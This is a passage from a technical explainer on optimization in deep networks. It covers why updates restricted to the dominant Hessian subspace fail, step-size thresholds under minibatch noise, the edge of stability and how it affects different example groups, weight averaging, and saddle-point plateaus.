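Here gₜ is the minibatch gradient and P is the projection onto the dominant subspace, which is recomputed at every step. Dom-SGD keeps only the dominant part of each update, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest.

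They measured alignment as ‖P∇L‖/‖∇L‖, without the squares in f_top, and switched algorithms when a running average of this ratio passed 0.95. At that value, the dominant part has about 90% of the gradient's squared length. By the first-order argument, Dom-SGD should then lower the loss about 90% as fast as SGD, and Bulk-SGD only 10% as fast.

The main experiments used squared error and batches of 50 examples:

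| Network | Training data | Size of dominant subspace | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 SST2 sentences, labeled positive or negative | 2 | 0.001 |

The results were nearly the reverse of the prediction. Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling in all three networks and slowly rose over the long run. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD. At the time of the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the networks still had a lot to learn.

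Song and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved after the switch. Under Dom-SGD, the weights stayed near the switching point, while under SGD and Bulk-SGD they moved away quickly and at similar rates. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy and in two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-8. It failed when adapted to SGD with momentum and to Adam too, although these optimizers already put more of each update into the bulk subspace.

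The gradient's alignment with the outlier directions has been called "spurious" because the part of the gradient along those directions makes up most of its length but contributes almost nothing to lowering the loss.

### Where the alignment comes from

The alignment depends on minibatch noise. When Song and colleagues trained the same networks from the same starting points by full-batch gradient descent, alignment quickly fell to nearly 0 and stayed there. In the MNIST network, they switched from SGD to full-batch descent at step 20,000, and alignment dropped from about 1 to about 0 almost immediately. When they switched the other way, alignment jumped back to about 1. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly across both switches.

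The two algorithms also followed nearly the same path. The weights under SGD and under full-batch descent were much closer to each other than to their starting point. Two training runs can therefore follow nearly the same path even when the gradient points almost entirely along the sharp directions in one and almost entirely away from them in the other.

Stronger noise increased the alignment, whether it came from smaller batches or from Gaussian noise added to full-batch descent. The loss curves were similar for batch sizes from 50 to the full 5,000 examples, even though the alignments differed.

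Song and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a steep, narrow valley whose floor slopes gently downward. Noise keeps pushing the weights a little way up the walls. Because the walls are steep, the full-batch gradient there points mostly back toward the floor, and a step along it mainly undoes the last few pushes. Progress comes from the much smaller part of the gradient that points along the floor. Without noise, the weights settle on the floor and only that smaller part remains.

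These runs used learning rates small enough to keep the sharpness below the stability limit. At the edge of stability, overshooting also causes alignment. With full-batch descent and η = 0.1, alignment in the MNIST network was low until the sharpness reached the limit of 20, and then rose to nearly 1. The weights were overshooting from one wall to the other, as self-stabilization predicts, with no minibatch noise to push them up the walls. Restricting updates to the dominant subspace from step 2,500 again stopped the loss from falling, and removing the dominant part again did not slow training. With SGD at large learning rates, noise and overshooting both contribute to the alignment.

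### A valley with two weights

Song and colleagues reproduce the noise-driven case with the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

which has curvature 1000 along x and 1 along y. The dominant subspace is the x-axis. They start at (1, 1) with η = 0.0001, a twentieth of the stability limit on the learning rate for this bowl, so overshooting plays no part.

Full-batch descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. The gradient is (1000x, y), so it initially points almost entirely along x. But x shrinks so much faster that the two components of the gradient are about equal after 66 steps, and after 200 steps the x component is less than a millionth of the y component. Alignment falls to nearly 0, and y slowly approaches the minimum.

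To imitate SGD, they split the loss into two "examples", L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and pick one at random at each step. The two average to L, so the noise has mean zero. The update of x becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ ∓ 0.01yₜ

Each step removes a tenth of x and then adds noise of size 0.01y. The average of x², v, settles where v = 0.81v + 0.0001y². The typical size of x is therefore about 0.023y, or about 0.011 when y = 0.5.

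Take the point (0.01, 0.5), which is therefore typical of the run. The gradient there is (10, 0.5), and the alignment is

10 / √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.999

although the minimum is 0.5 away along y and only 0.01 away along x. The kicks shrink in proportion to y, so the alignment stays near 0.999 for the rest of the run.

The loss at this point is 0.175, of which y contributes 0.125. Under Dom-SGD, y stays at 0.5 while x keeps jittering, so the loss averages about 0.19 and never improves. Under Bulk-SGD, x stays at 0.01 while y shrinks, so the loss falls toward 0.05, the amount contributed by the frozen x. Ordinary SGD would eventually do better because its jitter shrinks along with y. The toy model therefore reproduces the failure of Dom-SGD exactly, but its Bulk-SGD matches SGD only for a while.

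A single step shows where the first-order argument goes wrong. The gradient along x is large, and to first order a step along it lowers the loss by 0.01. But the kick moves x to either 0.014 or 0.004 with equal probability, so the loss from x rises from 0.05 to 0.053 on average. The update along y raises the loss about half the time, but on average it lowers it by 0.000025, and these small decreases add up over thousands of steps.

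### Which step sizes lower the loss

Deng and colleagues turned this comparison into a theory of step sizes for bowls with any number of dimensions. Let λᵢ be the curvature along eigenvector i, cᵢ the distance from the minimum along it, and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. An SGD step changes the expected loss along that direction by

−ηλᵢ²cᵢ² + ½η²λᵢ³cᵢ² + ½η²λᵢκᵢ²

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, the second is the loss from overshooting, and the third is the loss from noise. The gain grows with η and the other two with η², so an update restricted to a set S of directions lowers the expected loss only if η is below

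η_S = 2Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²)

where the sums run over the directions in S. Without noise, and with a single direction, this is the familiar condition η < 2/λ.

In the two-weight example at (0.01, 0.5), the noise has a standard deviation of 50 along x and 1 along y. The formula gives a learning-rate threshold of about 0.000077 for the dominant direction and 0.4 for the bulk direction. At any learning rate between these thresholds, including the example's 0.0001, dominant updates raise the expected loss and bulk updates lower it, which matches what Song and colleagues saw in their networks. Without noise, the dominant threshold would be 0.002, about 26 times as high.

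The same bookkeeping predicts how the alignment changes. Deng and colleagues define a critical step size η*, which depends on the current weights. Below it, the sharp part of the gradient shrinks faster than the flat part, so the expected alignment falls. Above it, noise replenishes the sharp part faster than descent removes it, and the alignment rises. With one sharp direction and a much flatter one, the critical step size is approximately

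η* ≈ 2λ / (λ² + κ²/c²)

where all three quantities refer to the sharp direction. Far from the minimum, c is large and η* is close to 2/λ. As the weights approach the valley floor, c shrinks and so does η*. In the two-weight example it starts near 0.002 and has dropped to about 0.000077 at (0.01, 0.5), so a constant learning rate of 0.0001 begins below the critical value and ends up slightly above it.

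This leads to two phases under a constant learning rate. If the starting distance is large enough, alignment first falls, then rises and settles at a level set by the curvatures, the noise and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues simulated 30,000 steps on 500-dimensional bowls with 50 dominant dimensions. Both phases appeared at every ratio of dominant to bulk curvature, and the final alignment was closer to 1 at higher ratios.

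For small learning rates and noise that is equally strong in all directions, the squared alignment ends up at roughly the dominant eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. If the 50 dominant eigenvalues are 5 and the other 450 are 1, this is 250/700, or 0.36. If the dominant ones are 100, it is 0.92. With noise variance proportional to curvature, which is roughly what Ignashin and colleagues measured along the sharpest directions of a language model, these values rise to 0.74 and 0.999. A wide spread of curvatures and ordinary minibatch noise are therefore enough to produce strong alignment.

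The alignment can't stay at 1. Above a second threshold, it falls on average at any step size, because even weak noise in the bulk directions is enough to enlarge a bulk gradient that has almost vanished. Deng and colleagues call this high-alignment regime self-correcting. The gap between the threshold and 1 is proportional to 1/m², where m is the ratio of the smallest dominant eigenvalue to the largest bulk one, so for large m the regime covers only a narrow range of alignments.

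The theory assumes a quadratic loss, whose curvature never changes, and Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. The alignment theorems also take the number of dimensions to infinity while the dominant subspace remains a fixed fraction of them, but in the networks that Song and colleagues trained, the dominant subspace had two or ten dimensions out of thousands. The derivation of η_S is less restrictive because it uses only the mean and variance of the noise in one step, but it still requires the loss to be nearly quadratic over that step.

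The theory also has a limit near the end of training. At extremely high alignments, the two thresholds swap order, and bulk updates become the ones that require small steps. This reversal happens at lower alignments as the gradient shrinks. Deng and colleagues therefore restrict their explanation to training before the loss converges, which is when Song and colleagues made their switches.

### Evidence from other training methods

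In Local SGD, several processors, called workers, start from the same weights, take a few SGD steps separately, and then average their weights. This reduces communication and gives another way to test the claim. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) used four workers that averaged their weights every five steps. They followed Song and colleagues' protocol closely, training small networks on 5,000 examples each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SST2.

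The full-batch gradient again aligned with the dominant subspace, but the loss stalled or diverged when the averaged update was restricted to that subspace. With only the bulk part of the update, the loss closely followed that of ordinary Local SGD and sometimes fell slightly faster.

The differences between the workers also indicate where the noise goes. For M workers taking τ steps each, Dimlioglu and colleagues derive that the variance of a worker's distance from the average, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, is approximately

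η²(1 − 1/M) σ² Σ_q (1 − ηλ)^(2q)

where q runs from 0 to τ − 1 and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along that eigenvector. They assume that σ² grows at least in proportion to λ.

In this formula, higher curvature increases the noise variance but shrinks the sum. With η = 0.05 and τ = 5, as in the MNIST experiment, the sum is about 1.3 for a sharp direction with λ = 10 and 5 for a flat one with λ = 0.01, because gradient descent pulls the workers back together faster along the sharp direction between averaging steps. But the noise variance is 1,000 times larger along the sharp direction, so the workers still disagree much more there, with about 270 times the variance.

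As a check, they stored the workers' most recent deviations from the average and removed the part of the full-batch gradient that lay in their span. This removed a substantial part of the gradient's dominant component in all three networks, and storing more deviations removed more of it. The effect was strongest on SST2, where the dominant subspace has only two dimensions.

In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without computing a Hessian. They estimated the directions in which the gradients of individual examples vary most around their batch average, and removed those directions from every update. In image classification, this took away most of the gradient's length without harming learning. They also note that an outdated estimate of a subspace interrupts learning if training keeps only that subspace, but merely makes the updates noisier if training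 removes it.

Rescaling the two parts leads to the same conclusion as removing them. *BSFA* (2025) multiplied the dominant and bulk parts of each SGD update by separate factors after 4,000 steps. Changing the dominant factor hardly affected how fast the loss fell, while changing the bulk factor affected it strongly.

All these results come from classification tasks, and most from small networks trained on a few thousand examples. The rule of one dominant direction per class is also hard to apply to a large language model. The experiments provide strong evidence that learning in small classifiers doesn't happen inside the dominant subspace, but they don't show where the boundary between useful and useless directions would lie in a much larger model.

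### What happens without the dominant part

If the dominant part of the gradient were only noise, removing it should allow a higher learning rate. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh tested this on the MNIST subset by training with SGD for 6,000 steps and then switching to Bulk-SGD, which removes the dominant part, in some runs with a larger learning rate. The loss immediately fell faster than under SGD at the same learning rate, but later became unstable.

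Bulk-SGD was also unstable when they used it from the first step. At larger learning rates the loss often diverged or spiked, with different architectures and activation functions and with both squared error and cross-entropy. Their results for a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the top 20 directions removed, show how strongly this depends on the learning rate. The ranges cover three sizes of the sample used to estimate the Hessian:

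| Learning rate | Test accuracy with SGD | Test accuracy with Bulk-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.7% | 37.6% to 38.4% |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 19.9% to 32.5% |

Changes in sharpness explain much of this. Under SGD the sharpness rose and then leveled off, but under Bulk-SGD it kept rising, and the gradient grew instead of shrinking. Song and colleagues saw the same tendency in their MNIST network. Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness, Bulk-SGD raised it faster than SGD did, and at the edge of stability the full-batch version of Bulk-SGD raised it above 2/η. This fits the earlier account of why oscillation lowers the sharpness, because Bulk-SGD removes the movement across the valley.

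A sharpness above 2/η would do no harm if the updates avoided every unstable direction, but Bulk-SGD may not avoid them all. Zakarin and Singh found that eigenvalues rose across the whole spectrum, not only in the dominant subspace. With 20 directions removed, the 21st eigenvalue can pass 2/η, and Bulk-SGD still moves along its eigenvector. They also recomputed the dominant subspace only every ten steps in these runs, so the updates could include some movement along sharp directions as the eigenvectors turned. Both effects would grow with the learning rate.

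The dominant directions may also matter for learning at the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, it continued to lower the loss until about step 50, and did so faster than Bulk-SGD. This may be because the weights were still high on the valley walls, where moving down lowered the loss by more than the noise raised it. In the step-size theory, this corresponds to a large c and a high threshold for dominant updates. After this early period, Dom-SGD failed regardless of when they made the switch.

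### Which of the other directions matter?

Bulk-SGD excludes only a few directions, so its success doesn't show how many of the remaining ones a network needs. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, define "the bulk" differently, so their finding that training restricted to their bulk fails doesn't contradict the success of Bulk-SGD.

Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits and computed how each final weight depends on each initial one. This gave a 4,810 × 4,810 matrix, the training Jacobian, whose singular values measure how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change in the initial weights. About 500 singular values were above 1, so training magnified changes along those directions. About 750 were below 1, so training shrank changes along those directions. About 3,000 were extremely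 close to 1, so training left changes along those directions almost untouched. Belrose and Scherlis call this last group of directions the bulk.

Moving the weights along these directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, so it is unsurprising that SGD confined to them made no progress unless the subspace was widened to about 4,000 dimensions. SGD worked essentially as well as ordinary training when confined to the complement, to about 300 of the directions with the smallest singular values, or to about 1,000 of those with the largest.

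As Song and colleagues define it, the bulk of a ten-class network with 4,810 weights would be the 4,800 directions other than the ten sharpest. Most of the 3,000 inert directions presumably lie in the bulk, since directions that barely affect the output have almost no curvature. If so, the two results are compatible, and learning happens mostly in the bulk but only in a fraction of its directions.

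Song and colleagues cite another experiment that narrows the fraction much further. Li and co-authors trained a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 inside a subspace of only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. They took those dimensions from the path the weights had followed in sampled training runs, not from the Hessian. In the two-weight example, the main direction of such a path would be close to the y-axis, while the dominant subspace is the x-axis. A network can therefore learn in a tiny subspace, as long as it isn't the sharpest one.

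AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, choose directions by the gradient instead of the curvature. They compute all the eigenvectors vᵢ of the Hessian and score each by its share of the gradient's squared length:

aᵢ = (g·vᵢ)² / ‖g‖²

The eigenvectors' scores add up to 1. The method keeps the smallest set of eigenvectors whose scores reach a chosen total, and updates this set as training proceeds. The tests used physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. On four standard equations, training inside these small, changing subspaces matched training in the full space when a line search set the step size.

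Their method needs a total very close to 1. In the two-weight example at (0.01, 0.5), the x direction scores 0.9975 and the y direction only 0.0025, so a cutoff of 0.99 would keep only x and fail as Dom-SGD does, even though the remaining progress is along y. A complete eigendecomposition is feasible only for small networks, and physics-informed networks have unusually uneven curvature, so it is unclear whether so few directions are enough in ordinary classifiers or language models.

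## How do outliers slow the learning of everything else?

Most of the decrease in the loss comes from movement along flat directions. But SGD uses one learning rate for every direction, and the sharpest direction limits how large that rate can be. An outlier direction can therefore slow training even when the network has nothing to learn along it.

### The speed limit on a bowl

Take a bowl with curvature 1000 along x and 1 along y. Gradient descent is stable on it only if the learning rate is below 2/1000, or 0.002. Each step multiplies y by 1 − η, so y shrinks by at most 0.2% per step, and reducing it a hundredfold takes about

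ln 100 / 0.002 ≈ 2,300 steps

If the x direction didn't exist, a learning rate of 1 would bring y to its minimum in a single step.

Reducing the error by a factor F along a direction with curvature λ takes about (λ₁/2λ) ln F steps, where λ₁ is the sharpness. Doubling the sharpness therefore doubles the number of steps needed along every flat direction.

A few outlier examples are enough to cause this. In the earlier one-weight model, 1% of the images contained sky and responded 20 times as strongly as the others to the weight for "sky means plane". Suppose that the network also has a weight that has nothing to do with sky, with a curvature of 0.01. The time needed to reduce the error in that weight a hundredfold depends on the images with sky and on the batch size:

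| Images with a strong response to sky | Batch size | Largest stable learning rate | Steps for the unrelated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 2 | 230 |
| 1% | Full dataset | 0.40 | 1,150 |
| 1% | 128 | 0.25 | 1,840 |
| 1% | 16 | 0.067 | 6,900 |

In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested the speed limit by rescaling the dominant and bulk parts of each update separately. Tripling both parts made the loss diverge, but tripling only the bulk part sped up training substantially. Enlarging only the dominant part caused more frequent loss spikes, and shrinking it made training smoother.

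They then halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part while training two larger image networks by SGD with momentum. The networks reached in 50 passes through the data the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD reached in 200, not counting the considerable computation needed to find the sharp directions. On a bowl, this rescaling would be stable only if every bulk eigenvalue were below 1/(2η), a quarter of the usual limit. The method therefore suits networks with a wide gap between the outliers and the bulk. Where the eigenvalues decline gradually, more directions would have to be treated as sharp.

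### Why a real network is different

On a quadratic bowl, the curvature is fixed and determines the largest usable learning rate. In a network, self-stabilization holds the sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so the learning rate also determines how sharp the loss becomes. A network that would reach a sharpness of 2,000 with tiny steps therefore doesn't necessarily need a learning rate below 0.001.

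Cohen and colleagues' paper on central flows separates two effects of the learning rate η. It sets how fast the weights move along their smoothed path, and it confines that path to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A larger learning rate therefore moves the weights faster through a smaller region. In full-batch training, larger rates usually lower the loss faster as long as the run doesn't diverge, so the added speed usually outweighs the drawback of the smaller region.

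That cost is easy to calculate when only one direction is unstable. At the edge of stability, the smoothed path follows the gradient with its component along ∇S removed, where S is the sharpness. The loss along the path therefore changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖²(1 − cos²φ)

where φ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. Without the limit, the factor in parentheses would be 1.

The two-weight model of self-stabilization, with one more weight z, shows what the factor means:

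L = ½sx² − αs − γz

Here s is the curvature along x, and changing z lowers the loss without affecting the sharpness. Below the sharpness limit, each step lowers the loss by about η(α² + γ²). At the limit, s can't grow any further, so each step lowers the loss by only about ηγ². Progress is half as fast if α = γ and stops if γ = 0. The limit therefore slows learning only to the extent that learning would make the loss sharper.

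### Which examples learn more slowly

The loss in these formulas is an average over the whole dataset, and the cost need not fall equally on every example. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) measured how it is shared. They used the car-and-truck classifier from the earlier experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units, and trained it on 10,000 images by full-batch gradient descent with squared error. They tracked the shifted images (the "distant" group below), the mislabeled images and two groups of unaltered ones, with 50 images in each group:

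| Group | How the researchers made it | Squared cosine with the top eigenvector | Learning at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Images close to the average of their class | 0.02 | Slower |
| Boundary | Images whose 50 nearest neighbors are split most evenly between the classes | 0.09 | Slower |
| Distant | Typical images pushed away from the other class | 0.68 | Faster |
| Mislabeled | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | Faster |

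The squared cosines measure how closely each group's gradient aligned with the top eigenvector shortly after the run reached the edge of stability. The researchers made the distant images by shifting each one by three times the difference between the average car image and the average truck image.

To isolate the effect of training at the edge of stability, they split each run in two when its sharpness reached the stability limit of 200. One branch kept the learning rate of 0.01 and stayed at the edge. The other continued at 0.005, which raised the limit to 400, so it was off the edge until its sharpness reached 400. They compared the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, so two steps at 0.005 counted as one step at 0.01.

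The branch that stayed at the edge had a lower loss than the other branch on the distant and mislabeled images, but a higher loss on the typical and boundary images. For the mislabeled images, faster learning means the network was memorizing wrong labels sooner.

Oscillation alone can't explain the advantage of the distant images. Halving the learning rate at the edge of stability changes the factor 1 − ηS from −1 to 0, so a single step removes most of the swing along the sharpest direction. This should lower the loss most for the distant images, which are the most sensitive to that direction.

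The comparison doesn't show that the network would learn typical images faster per step at the lower learning rate. The lower-rate branch took twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so it would have to make more than twice as much progress over that distance to train faster.

### Why some groups gain

Kwag and colleagues explain the split with the theory of self-stabilization. Per unit of learning rate times steps, the smoothed path at the edge moves by

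−∇L − (α/β)∇S

where α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖², as before. The loss ℓₖ on group k therefore falls at the rate

∇ℓₖ·∇L + (α/β)∇ℓₖ·∇S

The part containing ∇S is the effect of the edge. It is positive for a group whose loss falls when the sharpness falls. Averaging over the whole training set turns ∇ℓₖ into ∇L and this part into −α²/β, which is never positive, so the edge slows learning on average. If some groups gain, the others must lose more in total.

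Computing ∇S requires third derivatives of the loss, so in most experiments Kwag and colleagues used a proxy that takes less computation, (∇ℓₖ·v₁)², where v₁ is the top eigenvector. They checked it against the exact quantity, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81 after normalization. The rankings put the same group first at 77% of the checkpoints, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The stand-in is large only if the group's gradient points along v₁ and hasn't shrunk away. Kwag and colleagues used the two controls from the earlier experiment to test each condition:

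- **Alignment.** When they moved the distant images in random directions, which destroyed the group's alignment with v₁, the difference between the branches largely disappeared.
- **Persistence.** With cross-entropy, which made the distant images' gradients tiny, only the mislabeled images still gained from the edge.

The advantage also shifts from one group to another during training. Once the run was at the edge, the distant images' alignment with v₁ weakened as the network fitted them, and v₁ turned toward the boundary images. In the branch with the lower learning rate, the distant images stayed aligned with v₁ until the sharpness reached the new limit.

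### Does this happen with ordinary images?

The distant images in these experiments were extreme by design, with some pixel values outside the valid range. In unaltered images, the rank correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with v₁ rose from −0.11 before the edge to 0.39 at it. This supports the condition on alignment but doesn't show that the network learns unusual photographs faster.

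An experiment with images of cats and dogs gives more direct evidence. The boundary images, which were unaltered photographs, were further from their class averages than the artificially distant images. They also had the strongest pull along v₁ and gained most from the edge of stability. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the distant images more than three times as far, the advantage moved back to the distant images.

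Which groups gain most also depends on the network. With cars and trucks, the distant images gained most under SGD with batches of 128 and under gradient descent with momentum. In a convolutional network, both the distant and the mislabeled images gained, and in a small residual network, the mislabeled ones gained most.

On small ImageNet photographs with two or three classes, training at the edge helped the distant images and hurt every other group. With five or ten classes, all four groups learned more slowly at the edge. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to competition among several sharp directions. The five- and ten-class runs also reached the edge later, when the network had already fitted the distant images. The trade-off is therefore best established for two-class problems and small networks.

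### How this fits with learning in the bulk

These results seem to conflict with the finding that training works just as well without the dominant part of each update. If the sharp directions contribute almost nothing to learning, it is odd that the network learns examples aligned with them faster.

But Song and colleagues measured the total loss, while Kwag and colleagues measured how progress is shared among examples. The distant and mislabeled groups together make up 1% of the data. If the edge lowered their average loss by 0.2 and raised the average loss on the other 9,900 images by 0.002, the total loss would barely change, even though the loss on those two groups had fallen substantially.

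Oscillation along v₁, the sharpest direction, causes the extra movement, but most of that movement is in other directions. Kwag and colleagues found that ∇S is only weakly aligned with v₁, with a median squared cosine of 0.05, so about 95% of the squared length of the extra movement lies outside v₁.

Bulk-SGD removes the dominant part of each update, which eliminates the oscillation that causes the extra drift but still allows movement along those other directions. It should therefore match SGD on the total loss but divide the progress differently among the four groups. Tracking the groups under Bulk-SGD would test this.

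### Progress hidden behind oscillation

Outliers can also make learning look slower than it is. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the loss rises on about half of all training examples at each step, under both SGD and full-batch gradient descent. They suggest that many images contain a small amount of the features that are extreme in the outliers, so the loss oscillates weakly across the whole dataset.

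Swings of this kind make steady progress hard to see. If the examples' changes in loss at each step follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.4, then 49.9% of the examples get worse at each step. The average loss still falls by 1 over a thousand steps if the swings cancel over time.

The total loss can hide progress in the same way. At the edge of stability, the curvature along an unstable direction is about 2/η, so a swing with variance σ² adds ½(2/η)σ² = σ²/η to the average loss. With several unstable directions, Cohen and colleagues add up the variances:

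average measured loss ≈ loss on the smoothed path + (total variance)/η

They prove that the loss on the smoothed path never rises, but the measured loss can stay flat if the oscillation grows. With η = 0.01, suppose the loss on the path falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while the typical size of the oscillation grows from 0.030 to 0.037. The amount the oscillation adds to the loss rises from 0.09 to about 0.137, so the measured loss barely changes, from 0.39 to 0.387.

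Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, trained several kinds of network, including GPT-2 medium, with full-batch Adam and related optimizers. Near the edge of stability, consecutive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions. The loss was much smoother, and often lower, at averaged weights than at the weights themselves.

The best spacing between averaged weights depends on what causes the oscillation. When the weights overshoot, consecutive positions are on opposite walls of the valley, so the average of two neighboring steps is close to the valley floor. When minibatch noise causes the oscillation, the displacement changes more slowly. In the earlier valley with curvatures 1000 and 1, each step kept nine-tenths of the displacement along x and added new noise. Averaging two neighboring steps removes only 5% of the variance, while averaging two steps that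 are 50 apart removes about half.

This agrees with *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023). Its model of SGD predicts that averaging just two sets of weights many steps apart significantly improves accuracy. The model also matched how more elaborate averages behaved in training on ImageNet.

Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect because it shrinks the oscillation. Part of the sudden fall in loss after a scheduled cut may therefore be progress the network had already made. In the experiments of *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), the final weights from SGD converged only after the learning rate was lowered almost to zero. A running average of the weights, kept separately so it didn't affect training, gave good results at fairly high learning rates and could replace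 the last phase of the decay.

Rosenfeld and Risteski propose that outliers also hide what most of the network's weights are doing. They trained a ResNet-56 with a variant of SGD that takes fixed-size steps on weights with large gradients and ordinary steps on the rest, which made up 70% to 80% of the weights. Changing the learning rate for this majority over seven orders of magnitude, or setting it to zero, made no real difference to the loss or the test accuracy. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that a useful part of the network could grow unnoticed until the dominant signals weaken. The experiment shows that a minority of weights dominates training, but it is weak evidence for hidden growth, because weights that can be frozen without any effect may not be learning anything when trained.

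Averaging the weights is also a practical way to check why a loss curve is flat. If the loss is clearly lower at the averaged weights, or falls within a few steps of cutting the learning rate, oscillation was hiding progress. Otherwise, the flat stretch probably has another cause.

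## Do outliers cause plateaus?

Outliers can lengthen a plateau or make training look as if it has reached one, but plateaus can also occur without them. Under gradient flow, the weights can't overshoot and there is no minibatch noise, so sharp directions don't slow training. Many networks still plateau under gradient flow because their weights start near a saddle point. With SGD, a plateau can also occur because the useful part of the gradient is so weak at first that noise hides it.

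### A steep valley with a nearly flat floor

In a steep valley, the walls limit the learning rate and the floor slopes so gently that progress along it is slow. On a fixed bowl the training loss can't truly plateau, but accuracy on new data can. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) analyzes a linear classifier with one fast direction and one slow direction, whose curvature is ε. The fast part of the weights settles within about 1/η steps. The test error then starts to fall only when the slow part, ν, has shrunk below a threshold T. If ν shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηε per step, this takes about

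ln(|ν₀|/T) / (ηε)

steps. With η = 1, ε = 0.001 and ν₀ ten times T, the test error stays level for about 2,300 steps. The theorem requires two further conditions, and if either fails there is no plateau.

Here an outlier lengthens the plateau because a sharper valley wall requires a smaller learning rate η. Growing oscillation between the walls can also hide progress along the valley floor, making the training loss look flat.

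### Saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. A network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, is enough to produce one. If the correct product is 1, the loss is

L(u, v) = ½(1 − uv)²

At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss curves downward in the direction in which both weights grow together. If both start at the same small value a, gradient flow gives

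da/dt = a(1 − a²)

so a grows exponentially at first. Starting from a = 0.001, the loss takes 5.8 units of time to fall from 0.5 to 0.405, and only 2.2 more to fall to 0.005. This is a true plateau, and neither eigenvalue is an outlier.

Sharp directions elsewhere in a network can still prolong a plateau by limiting the learning rate η. Under gradient descent, a displacement along a direction with Hessian eigenvalue −μ grows by a factor of 1 + ημ per step, so it takes about ln F/(ημ) steps to grow F-fold. If the sharpness λ₁ limits η to at most 2/λ₁, the escape takes at least λ₁ ln F/(2μ) steps.

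Adding layers makes the starting point flatter. With three weights and the loss ½(1 − uvw)², every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue even though some directions lower the loss. If all three weights equal a, then da/dt ≈ a² at first, and a escapes the plateau after about 1/a₀ units of time, where a₀ is its initial value. From a₀ = 0.001 this takes about 1,000 units, compared with about 7 for two weights. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the length of this first plateau for deep networks with smooth activations, if the inputs are correlated with the targets.

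### Interchangeable neurons

Many saddle points come from a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's output. Let d be the difference between the two neurons' weights. The swap turns d into −d and leaves the loss the same, so the slope of the loss along d is zero at d = 0. Identical neurons therefore receive identical gradients and never separate. Nearly identical neurons separate at a rate limited by the curvature along d.

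Saad and Solla found this symmetry in 1995 with methods from statistical physics. They studied a two-layer "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher" network, with the student's second layer held fixed. According to Gopalani and Hu's summary, the student's first-layer weights are in a symmetric state during the early plateau, and the loss drops when the weights leave that state.

In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari showed how to use a smaller network to construct points where gradient descent can stall. They start with a trained network whose gradient is zero and copy one neuron, which has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Both copies keep w, and their outgoing weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. The output stays the same and the gradient stays zero for any γ, so the wider network has a whole line of these points.

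To find out whether training can leave the line, move the copies' incoming weights by (1 − γ)δ and −γδ. Their first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ

where B is the average over the data of aσ″(w·x)(∂ℓ/∂f)xxᵀ, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. If B has both positive and negative eigenvalues, there is a way down for any γ other than 0 or 1. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the way down exists only when γ is below 0 or above 1, and training can get stuck in between. The downward curvature comes entirely from the curvature of the network's outputs, the second part of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton part, which produces the sharp outliers, adds nothing to it.

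The stuck region is less common in ordinary networks, which usually have biases (constants added to each neuron's input). With one input and no bias, B is a single number, so its eigenvalues can't have mixed signs. Adding a bias makes B a 2 × 2 matrix, whose eigenvalues can. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports that adding biases drastically reduced the number of these regions.

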